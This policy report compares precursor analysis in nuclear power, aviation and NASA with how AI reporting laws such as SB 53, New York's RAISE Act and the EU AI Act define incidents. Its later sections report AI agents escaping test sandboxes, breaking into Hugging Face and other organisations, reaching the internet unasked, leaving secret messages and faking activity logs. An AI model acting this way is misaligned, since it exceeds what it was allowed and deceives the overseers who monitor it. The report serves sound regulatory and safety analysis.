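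The NRC did notice an increase in precursors involving diesel generator failures. It identified 16 in 2022–2024, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. The ten-year trend was still not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.2.

Comparisons across decades are harder still. The 74 precursors are the lowest total for any ten-year period, but plants also report far fewer events than they used to. Lochbaum counted 3,861 reports in 1981, 1,911 a decade later and 370 in the 2013 fiscal year, and he attributes the decline mainly to changes in the reporting rules. Most of the lost reports were probably about minor events, so losing them should have reduced the number of precursors much less than the number of reports. The models now also include earthquakes and high winds, which should have raised the precursor count. Part of the fall in precursors is therefore likely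 to be real.

The most serious events give better evidence of improvement, since plants are unlikely to have stopped reporting them. The NRC lists at least 34 significant precursors from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one, the Davis-Besse vessel head, from the 2000s. It had identified no others by July 2024. The probabilities for the 1970s events came from crude models, and INPO disputed many of them, but the decline continued after the NRC introduced plant-specific models, starting with the events of 1994.

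## How do industries without full risk models rank their precursors?

Most industries have no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, so they can't calculate how likely each event was to end in an accident and use rougher estimates instead. Aviation regulators and airlines score an event by the safeguards that were still in place, and NASA asks experts to grade its anomalies. In the simplest method, someone reads the reports and picks out the worrying ones.

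### Which events to collect

An organisation first has to decide which events people should report. The National Academy of Engineering committee compared narrow and broad definitions of a precursor. A narrow definition sets a minimum severity in advance. The NRC's rule uses a probability, but a rule could instead require the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. A broad definition covers almost any defect or abnormal event, even one that reduced the safety margin only slightly, and leaves the sorting for later.

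The committee chose a broad definition for its own study: the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents.

Narrow definitions can discourage useful reports. The committee cites cases from the chemical industry in which staff noticed events that managers would have wanted to know about but didn't report them because the events didn't fit the programme's definition.

Broad definitions can produce more reports than an organisation can process. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for US aviation, received about 2,900 reports a month in the early 2000s and had the resources to log only 15 to 20% of them. It still had to select events, but only after people had reported them. The committee thought false alarms were a particular problem where every report requires substantial analysis or repair. It also wanted organisations with broad definitions to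 recognise that reporting an event doesn't mean judging it to be serious.

Some hospitals detect precursors automatically. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the ordering software warns the doctor before the patient gets the drug. According to the committee, such systems often find more events than voluntary reporting does. But they generally find only clear signals that people already know to be dangerous, and staff may ignore the warnings if there are too many.

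### Counting the remaining barriers

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood its instructions for approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew that hadn't heard about the danger made a similar mistake and flew into the same mountain, killing everyone on board. In response, the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses.

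An EU regulation sets a standard method for deciding which shared aviation reports are urgent. Under *The common European risk classification scheme* (2020), published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), an assessor first chooses the most likely type of accident that the event could have become. There are ten types, including airborne collisions, runway collisions and collisions with terrain. The assessor then estimates how many people could have died. Together these give a severity letter, from E for injuries only up to X for more than 100 deaths.

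The second step is to work out which safeguards still stood between the event and the accident. The scheme lists eight, in a fixed order, and gives each a weight:

| Order | Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2 | Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3 | Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4 | People noticing the danger and acting | 2 |
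| 5 | Warning systems, and people's response to them | 3 |
| 6 | Late recovery | 1 |
| 7 | Protections that limit the outcome, including luck | 1 |
| 8 | Low energy, for a few accident types only | 1 |

The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the accident and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that remained. Earlier barriers don't count, because they didn't stop the event. A table converts the total into a whole-number score from 0 to 9, where 0 means the accident happened. EASA calls this score the probability of the accident, although a higher score means the accident was less likely.

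In the United near miss, for example, the potential accident was a collision with terrain, and its severity would be X if more than 100 people could have died. The rest of the score depends on what stopped the descent. The table below gives three possibilities, assuming all the later barriers remained. The low-energy barrier doesn't apply to this type of accident.

| What prevented the crash | Weights added | Score | Colour | Numerical value |
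|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew noticed the mistake early | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |
| A warning sounded and the crew climbed | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| The crew saw the mountain at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |

The colours can help an authority decide how urgently to act. Red means high risk, yellow means elevated risk, and green means low risk. Analysts still keep green events as data because they might matter more in combination with other events.

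The numerical values let analysts add events together. A crash that could kill more than 100 people has a value of 1,000,000, and each additional point on the barrier score divides the value by ten. If a crash that happened is assigned a probability of 1, an X1 event has an implied conditional probability of 10⁻¹ and an X3 event has one of 10⁻³. EASA doesn't present the values this way, but read like this, the scheme has much in common with an event tree. Since two units of weight correspond to roughly a factor of ten, a weight of 2 implies that a barrier fails about once in ten demands, and a weight of 3 implies about once in thirty.

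The scheme is therefore close to multiplying branch probabilities, but it uses the same probabilities for every airline and aircraft. It also treats successes much as the NRC does, because it gives the barrier that stopped the accident its ordinary weight, as if that barrier could have failed.

On this reading, an event that could have killed more than 100 people becomes yellow at an implied probability of 10⁻⁴ and red at 10⁻². The NRC's precursor threshold of 10⁻⁶ is much lower, but it isn't directly comparable because the NRC's probabilities come from models of individual plants, while EASA's come from eight weights.

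A small judgement can change an event's colour. Suppose a warning saved the United flight, but the assessor decides that nothing would have softened a collision with a mountain and leaves out the "protections" barrier. The total falls from 5 to 4, which changes the score from X3 to X2, raises the numerical value tenfold and turns the event from yellow to red. Removing the same barrier from a total of 6 would have had no effect, because the scheme gives totals of 5 and 6 the same score.

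The scheme also has no adjustment for common-cause failures. Noticing the danger, responding to a warning and recovering late can all depend on the same crew, and a crew that has misunderstood its instructions might fail at all three. An assessor can allow for this by marking the later barriers as failed, even without direct evidence, but the scheme doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail together.

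### A matrix that airlines can adjust

Airlines also use an older, simpler method called Event Risk Classification, which the Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group developed. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, describes it as a variation on the ordinary risk matrix.

An ordinary risk matrix combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. In the ARMS version, the assessor considers the most credible accident the event could have become, then judges how effective the remaining barriers were. ICAO stresses that the most credible accident isn't necessarily the worst one. For example, if an airliner rolls slowly off a runway onto grass, the worst outcome might be a fire that kills everyone, but a more credible one might be a few injuries and a damaged aircraft.

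The two answers select a box in a four-by-four grid of values. ARMS (2008) presented an early version in which the values ran from 1 to 1,000, and most steps towards a worse outcome or weaker barriers roughly tripled the value. In the version in ICAO's guidance, the values run from 1 to 2,500 and fall into green, yellow and red bands, and a high value can lead to urgent action or an investigation.

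An airline can change both the values and the bands to fit its own operations, so a score of 500 at one airline may not mean the same as a score of 500 at another. EASA's fixed weights avoid this problem, but they can't reflect differences in how well airlines' barriers work.

An ARMS score applies only to the event itself, not to any continuing problem behind it. *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) makes the same distinction. A near miss might deserve a high score because only luck prevented a crash, even if the circumstances are unlikely to recur, while a minor fault that happens every week might score low each time and still be the bigger problem. Airlines can add up the scores of similar events to look for such faults, and the ARMS group designed a separate method for assessing continuing safety problems.

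### NASA's graded anomalies

NASA began work on its own method in February 2007, four years after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and pierced the heat shield on the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere.

The National Academy of Engineering committee reports that observers had by then found foam strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with good enough photographs to show them. The accident investigators concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had increasingly come to regard the strikes as harmless or as an acceptable risk. But a run of safe flights is weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. Even 65 harmless strikes in a row would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a disaster risk of up to about 4.5% per strike.

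NASA's *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (2011) started from the NRC's precursor programme. NASA counts an anomaly as a potential precursor if the mechanism behind it could have severe consequences in the future, even if the anomaly itself did no harm. Severe consequences usually mean the loss of the crew, the vehicle, the mission or its scientific results, but each NASA programme chooses its own definition. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) describes the purpose of the analysis as finding places where the real system behaves differently from the risk models.

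A team of engineers and risk analysts first tries to identify what caused the anomaly. It then asks whether the same mechanism could operate elsewhere in the vehicle, or more severely. For each possibility the team gives two grades:

- how likely the mechanism is to cause a specified failure, such as a pressure loss of more than 2 psi per minute
- how likely that failure is to have severe consequences

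The team uses the two grades together in place of a conditional probability. Splitting the judgement in two makes it easier to see where experts disagree, since one engineer might doubt that a leak will grow while another doubts that a larger leak would matter. The team also grades the quality of its evidence, then decides whether to drop the anomaly, watch for a trend or send it to analysts for risk modelling.

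*Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* (Maggio, Groen and colleagues) describes three trial sessions between 2007 and 2009 in which teams assessed more than 150 shuttle anomalies. The teams developed rules for screening out minor ones. They could drop a failure if the system had enough backups and the failure couldn't share a cause with others, set off further failures or damage nearby equipment. In the second session, they tightened this rule to count only backups that were actually available, rather than all those specified in the design.

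They also required a team to have at least two types of evidence before grading something as unlikely, and they didn't let it cite operating experience as proof that something would not happen. The second rule is similar to the NRC's refusal to give credit for observed successes, and it would have ruled out the argument that foam was safe because earlier strikes had been harmless.

Some participants argued that a failure must be minor because nobody had written a hazard analysis for it. Maggio and colleagues rejected this, since a missing analysis could just as well mean that nobody had appreciated the danger. If participants cited evidence they couldn't produce during the session, the team gave it a lower grade, which could raise the anomaly's priority by sending it for further analysis. The NRC's precursor programme, by contrast, used to leave events out of its count if it had too little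 information to analyse them.

The method can also reveal gaps in an existing risk model. NASA had a probabilistic risk assessment of the shuttle, but in the first session the team found an accident scenario that the analysts had left out as too unlikely. The team recommended reconsidering that decision.

The results for the heat shield are harder to interpret. Of the cases that passed screening, teams sent about 20% to risk modelling in the first two sessions but only 5% in the third. One reason was that NASA had introduced inspections and repairs in orbit, so the experts thought heat-shield damage was less likely to destroy the shuttle. They mostly put these anomalies on the watch list instead.

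This was probably reasonable, although the repairs had not yet been fully proven. Maggio and colleagues say the change started a discussion about how much credit to give a new safeguard before there is evidence that it works. The NRC faces a similar question when it estimates how likely operators are to repair a generator, but it can use records of past repairs.

### Do the scores predict accidents?

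The National Academy of Engineering committee found ample evidence that precursor programmes can improve safety. Airlines that routinely analysed flight data had changed their training, procedures and equipment as a result. Some hospitals had greatly reduced the harm from medication errors by installing automatic warnings. But these results show the value of collecting reports and acting on them, which could be high even if the precursors were ranked poorly. The committee knew of no comprehensive comparison of the programmes' costs and benefits.

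The accuracy of the scores is hard to test because airliners rarely crash and airlines try to fix the problems behind high-scoring events. If no accident follows a high score, the score may have been wrong or the repair may have worked.

The foam strikes are a partial exception, because a warning preceded the accident. In 1993, ten years before the Columbia accident, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck published a study of the chance that foam from the tank would damage the shuttle's heat-shield tiles badly enough to cause a burn-through on re-entry. They concluded that the chance was high enough to deserve attention. However, they used a probabilistic risk assessment, so their success is stronger evidence for detailed modelling than for scores based on barriers or expert grades.

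Agreement between assessors should be much easier to measure. A regulator could give the same 100 reports to several people and compare their scores. ICAO believes that ARMS is less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because the event has already happened, so the assessor doesn't have to guess how often it will occur. This is plausible, but ICAO gives no figures on agreement. Assessors could still differ considerably over which credible accident to choose and how strong the remaining barriers were.

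EEI, a trade association for US electric companies, has promoted precursor analysis as a potentially viable way to use brief conversations with workers before a job to judge how likely a serious injury or death is. The method can at least be tested, since injuries are more common than air crashes and each prediction comes before the work starts.

### What the scores take for granted

These schemes need less data than a full risk model, but they still depend on knowing a lot about how accidents happen. For example, one of the EU's ten accident types, "other injuries", covers events that could injure people in ways the other nine don't, and its highest severity level is for 20 to 100 deaths. An unfamiliar kind of accident that could kill 300 people would therefore be hard to score correctly, unless it resembled one of the familiar types.

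The schemes also need a list of barriers. ICAO says that an organisation must develop a barrier model suited to its work before using ARMS, and that the method was never meant for industries other than aviation. ICAO also lists as a weakness the method's assumption that accidents develop in sequence, with one failure leading to the next. An accident in which several working systems interact badly may have no failed barrier to count.

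Barrier weights are useful only if the barriers work about as well next year as they did last year. Aviation has an advantage here because aircraft designs stay in service for a long time and many airlines fly the same ones. Even so, the methods can go out of date. ICAO notes that nobody has reviewed the ARMS process since 2010 and that the group behind it no longer meets, though ICAO's *Summary of SRM methodologies and Tools* (2025) still includes the method in its training material.

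*Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, gives two reasons why people might recognise a warning only after an accident. They may have known about the cause but underestimated its likelihood, or not known about it at all. Barrier scores help mainly with the first problem, because an assessor can notice that a familiar safeguard keeps failing.

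NASA's method does more about the second, since its teams look for new ways that an anomaly could become dangerous. But to do this they need to understand the physical cause. In the shuttle trials, the teams couldn't explain some anomalies, so they had no basis for working out where else the problem might appear. In some of those cases they couldn't even specify which failure to worry about.

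## How do AI laws and reporting schemes decide which events count?

Most AI reporting laws count an event only if it has already caused harm. California and New York make one exception, for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Like ΔCDP, that phrase refers to an increase in risk, but neither law sets a minimum size for the increase or a baseline to measure it from.

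### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about every "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds:

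- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what it does), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

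The first three all require harm, so they exclude precursors almost by definition. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights. It could then run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is a plausible first step towards a catastrophe. But under SB 53, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

The second kind has a high threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these:

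- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If an AI agent acting alone launched a cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody, its developer would apparently not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

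Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it can miss precursors. It wouldn't cover a model that escaped and put lives in danger if nobody had been hurt yet and the model hadn't deceived its developer.

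### Deception as a precursor

The fourth kind of incident is the only one that can include an event that caused no harm, and its conditions are narrow. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer or another company, and the deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause wouldn't cover a model that openly ignored an instruction to shut down, even though such a model might be just as dangerous.

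The exclusion for evaluations makes sense, because researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, and reporting every success would produce many uninformative reports. But it can be hard to apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos model, at an early stage, in which a researcher asked it to escape from a closed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. If a model did something similar using deception, it would be debatable whether the evaluation had been "designed to elicit" all of its behaviour.

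The law's first public test came in July 2026. While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

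KQED attributes this result to the lack of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful, because the exclusion appears only in the deception clause. If a model killed someone during a test, the incident would still be reportable. The exclusion also covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking.

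There is also some evidence of deception. According to Mission Local's summary, an independent investigation published in late August by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs could well count as a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The official spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, and he did not say in the quoted remark which condition the hack failed to meet.

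### New York, Europe and the OECD

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. Neither state counts a fall in share prices as property damage, so a stock market loss of more than $1 billion couldn't make an event catastrophic.

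New York's deadline is much shorter. Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, or of learning enough to have a "reasonable belief" that it did. That standard allows for uncertainty only about whether an incident happened, and provides no way to judge how close it came to a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act requires harm as well. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

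- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the EU, a single death is enough to make an event a serious incident, so the threshold for harm is far lower than California's for a catastrophe. But a near miss that causes none of the qualifying harms doesn't count, however close it came to causing one.

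The provider of an AI system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. That likelihood concerns the cause of something that has already happened. An NRC analyst relies on the investigation, as far as possible, for the cause of an event, and then estimates what could have happened next. The EU test does not include this second step.

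Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the Code with SB 53 because both set deadlines according to severity. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. Such breaches aren't on the act's list of harms, so the Code may cover some events that haven't hurt anyone yet.

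The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published definitions in 2024 that distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A hazard causes no harm but could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include events that fall well short of an accident, but the definitions don't require anyone to report them.

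| Scheme | Harm | Wording about probability | Who judges first | Deadline | Are events without harm reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury; for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only some deception |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Developer | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | Only some deception |
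| EU AI Act | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Reasonable likelihood" that a high-risk system caused the harm | Provider | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; no undue delay for general-purpose models | No |
| EU Code of Practice | As in the AI Act, with a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | No wording about what could have happened next | Developer | 2 to 15 days | Possibly, for breaches |
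| OECD | Similar to the AI Act, but less severe harm counts | "Could plausibly lead to" an incident | Whoever uses the definition | None | Counted as hazards, but no duty to report |

None of these definitions includes a numerical probability. The numbers in SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to the size of the harm, the model or the company, or to deadlines and penalties.

The word "plausibly" in the OECD's definition of a hazard has the same weakness as the NRC contractors' verbal definition from 1982. Almost any malfunction could plausibly lead to harm if enough other failures followed. An AI agent that deletes the wrong file and one that breaks into a hospital's network could both count as hazards, and the definition gives no way to rank them.

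### What does "materially increased" mean?

Of these tests, the deception clause is the closest to ΔCDP. The definition of catastrophic risk gives the clause a rough end state, but the clause lacks ΔCDP's baseline, exposure time and threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. It then catches the model hiding its actions from a monitoring system and raises the estimate to 3 in 100,000. After a similar event, a second developer raises its estimate from 1,000 in 100,000 to 1,002 in 100,000. Both estimates rose by 2 in 100,000, but the first tripled while the second increased by 0.2%.

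If "materially increased" refers to relative change, only the first developer would clearly have to report. The company with the more dangerous model could treat the event as immaterial because its risk was already high. The NRC's plant-specific threshold for initiating events has a milder form of this problem. ΔCDP avoids the problem because it measures the absolute increase.

Duration matters too. If the increase of 2×10⁻⁵ per year lasted a full year, the added probability would be 20 times the NRC's threshold for a degraded condition. If the developer withdrew the model after ten days of use, the added probability would be about 5.5×10⁻⁷, just over half the threshold. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a quick withdrawal makes the increase less material.

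The baseline is the hardest part to supply. When a nuclear plant's diesel generator fails, the baseline is the same plant with a working generator. An AI developer might compare its model with what it believed about the model before the event, with an earlier model, or with a hypothetical version that doesn't deceive anyone. These baselines could give very different answers. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a little like subtracting a baseline. But this exclusion applies to the information a model gives people, so it is little help in judging deception.

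The word "demonstrates" seems to cover two cases. A model's deception might add to the danger, for example by letting it keep access to a system it would otherwise have lost. It might also add almost nothing on that occasion, but show that the model had always been more willing to deceive its developer than anyone thought. The nearest nuclear equivalent to the second case is a test that finds a generator has been broken for weeks, where the analyst counts the risk from when the fault began rather than from the test. For an AI model, that could mean counting from the day it was first used.

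A catastrophic risk under the law must also be "foreseeable", which excludes risks that a developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Like an event tree, the definition may therefore miss accidents that nobody has thought of, including some that an unexpected event ought to reveal.

### Judging the risk before the report

Nuclear plant operators mostly report observable failures, and the NRC then estimates the risk. Under the deception clause, an AI developer has to judge the risk itself to know whether it must report an event. If it decides that the increase in risk was immaterial, the state may never hear about the event and so be unable to check that decision.

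The developer also has a reason to decide that way, since a report could lead to an investigation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation, including a failure to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. But it would be hard to prove that a developer should have considered an increase material, because the law sets no threshold.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

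Some information about harmless events could still reach the state. Members of the public can submit reports, and large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, usually every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer might mention a worrying event in one of these summaries, but the law doesn't require them to list events.

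The incident reports will contain little information for calculating a probability. California's reporting form must include the date, a "short and plain" description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could give a probability among its reasons, but doesn't have to. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, in yearly reports from January 2027. Outside researchers would therefore struggle to apply their own test to these incidents, which they can do with the NRC's published analyses.

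### Proposals to widen the rules

California had considered a broader test in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or the escape or theft of its weights. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. This is plausible, because the bill's test required neither deception nor an injury. But the bill didn't set a numerical threshold for the increase in risk either.

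After the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This proposal is more like the NRC's reporting rules, because it names a kind of failure and doesn't require the developer to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. It is also narrow, since it wouldn't obviously cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without threatening another company's data.

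In September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), one aim is to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable. SB 53 already requires a yearly review, but only of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

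Neither the order, as reported, nor OpenAI's request includes a numerical probability. A developer could adopt one without any change in the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company wrote in its framework that it would treat an added catastrophe probability of, say, one in 100,000 as material, it would be legally bound by that number. However, the thresholds that the law requires developers to define are for a model's capabilities, and they can't show how close a particular event came to a catastrophe.

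A state could also use a probability to sort reports after it receives them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. Using a probability at that stage would be closer to the NRC's approach, and developers wouldn't have to agree on what "material" means before reporting. But the state would first need reports of events that caused no harm, and the law still doesn't cover most of those.

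## What would take the place of core damage for AI?

No AI outcome is as good an end state as core damage is for reactors. The closest is probably a copy of a frontier model running where its developer can't switch it off, whether a thief or the AI itself put it there. But that wouldn't cover a terrorist who gets help from a model through an ordinary account. AI also lacks a good equivalent of the reactor-year, the unit used to turn a count of nuclear events into a rate.

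### Why core damage works

Analysts can define core damage physically. Different US plant studies in the 1990s defined it by the temperature of the fuel's metal casing, the amount of oxidation, or the water level. According to Siu and colleagues, the fuel would release a substantial amount of radioactive material under any of these definitions.

Core damage is also a step that very different accidents have in common. A broken pipe and a cable fire both endanger the public mainly by overheating the reactor's fuel, so analysts can compare them by the probability that each would lead to core damage.

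Investigators can tell, at least afterwards, whether a reactor core was damaged, though the exact timing may be unclear. Nobody doubts that the cores at Fukushima were damaged, but analysts used computer simulations to estimate that one or two hours passed between the first damage to the fuel and its first movement.

Finally, core damage comes before public harm. An NRC policy statement defines severe accidents as those that substantially damage the core, whether or not the consequences outside the plant are serious. A full risk assessment has three levels. Level 1 ends at core damage, Level 2 follows the radioactive material out of the plant, and Level 3 estimates the effects on people. The precursor programme needs only Level 1, so its analysts don't have to model the weather or an evacuation.

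They can stop there because the NRC has a rough link between core damage and deaths. One of its safety objectives is that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer death risk of people living nearby. Siu and colleagues explain that core damage frequency is a surrogate for this objective and is easier to calculate. The frequency of large releases that happen before emergency measures can protect people is a surrogate for the risk of prompt death.

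These surrogates depend on the technology. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a paper from the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, describes the existing ones as objectives for light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. It also discusses a broader measure for a proposed rule that would cover other designs. Some of those designs use liquid fuel, so "core damage" would need a new meaning. AI changes faster than reactors do, so an end state that suits today's models might not suit later ones.

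### Four candidates

The table compares four possible AI end states with core damage.

| End state | Clear definition? | Do most routes to catastrophe pass through it? | Would anyone notice? | Does it come before public harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass casualties or very large loss | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but AI's role may be unclear | No |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | Mostly | No | Often not | Yes |
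| An AI system its operator can't stop | Only with a time limit | Only for loss of control | Only if someone tries to stop it | Not always |
| Completed help with a mass-casualty weapon | No | Only for misuse | Often not | Yes |

California and New York already define catastrophic risk by mass casualties and very large losses. People most want to prevent these outcomes, and using them as the end state would cover every route to catastrophe. But analysts would then have to estimate how likely each incident was to end in public harm, which would be like requiring a Level 3 nuclear risk assessment for every broken generator.

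Suppose an event left a one in 1,000 chance that somebody would steal a model's weights. One analyst thinks such a theft would lead to mass deaths one time in ten, and another thinks one time in 10,000. The first gets a conditional probability of 10⁻⁴ and the second gets 10⁻⁷. With a threshold of one in a million, only the first would call the event a precursor, even though they agree completely about the event itself. If theft were the end state, both would get 10⁻³. (These figures are illustrative.)

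Lawmakers and regulators have already singled out the theft of model weights, in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice. The definition is fairly clear, since the thief either has a complete working copy or doesn't, but some cases are awkward. A rival might train its own model to imitate the answers of another developer's model without copying any weights, and the definition doesn't apply to developers that publish their weights. The meaning of "frontier" also changes over time, so the theft of a particular model might count this year but not in three years.

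Theft of model weights is also easy to miss, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. The two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed. Nobody stole model weights, and an AI developer should have better security than most companies, but the incidents show that a digital intrusion, unlike a melted core, can go undetected.

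An AI system that its operator can't stop is closest to what many people mean by loss of control. Evaluators already look for signs of this before anyone is hurt. Anthropic reported that none of the models in its three incidents copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test, but says that none of them tried to break out of the isolated machines they were running on.

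It is hard to decide when an operator has lost control. The worst episode in the UK test lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026). Once a security alert went off, staff stopped every run within an hour. For most of the episode they didn't know what the agent was doing, but they could have stopped it at any time.

A workable definition might require that a copy of the system is still running 24 hours after its operator first tries to stop it. The 24 hours would be arbitrary, but so is the water level used to define core damage, two feet above the bottom of the fuel, and both can be measured. But this definition would exclude a hidden copy that nobody knew to stop. It would also exclude harm that an AI does while its operator can still stop it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, malicious software published by a model ran on 15 real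 systems in about an hour.

SB 53 lists help with a mass-casualty weapon as one route to catastrophe. If completing that help were the end state, it would come before any deaths. But there is no clear point at which the help is complete, because the same answer might be the last thing one person needed and useless to another. The developer may see the conversation but not what the user does next, and sees neither if the user runs a private copy of the model.

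A finished weapon would give the end state a physical definition. But the AI developer would probably be the last to know that the weapon existed, and analysts would have to estimate the chance of success at every stage of building it.

### Can one end state serve both misuse and loss of control?

A difference in intent doesn't by itself require a different end state. A saboteur or a corroded valve could cause the same core damage.

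The nuclear precedent is narrower than this, though, because the one-in-a-million threshold has mostly been applied to accidents. The NRC's precursor programme doesn't evaluate security-related event reports, and Siu and colleagues list security scenarios among those that published core damage estimates typically leave out.

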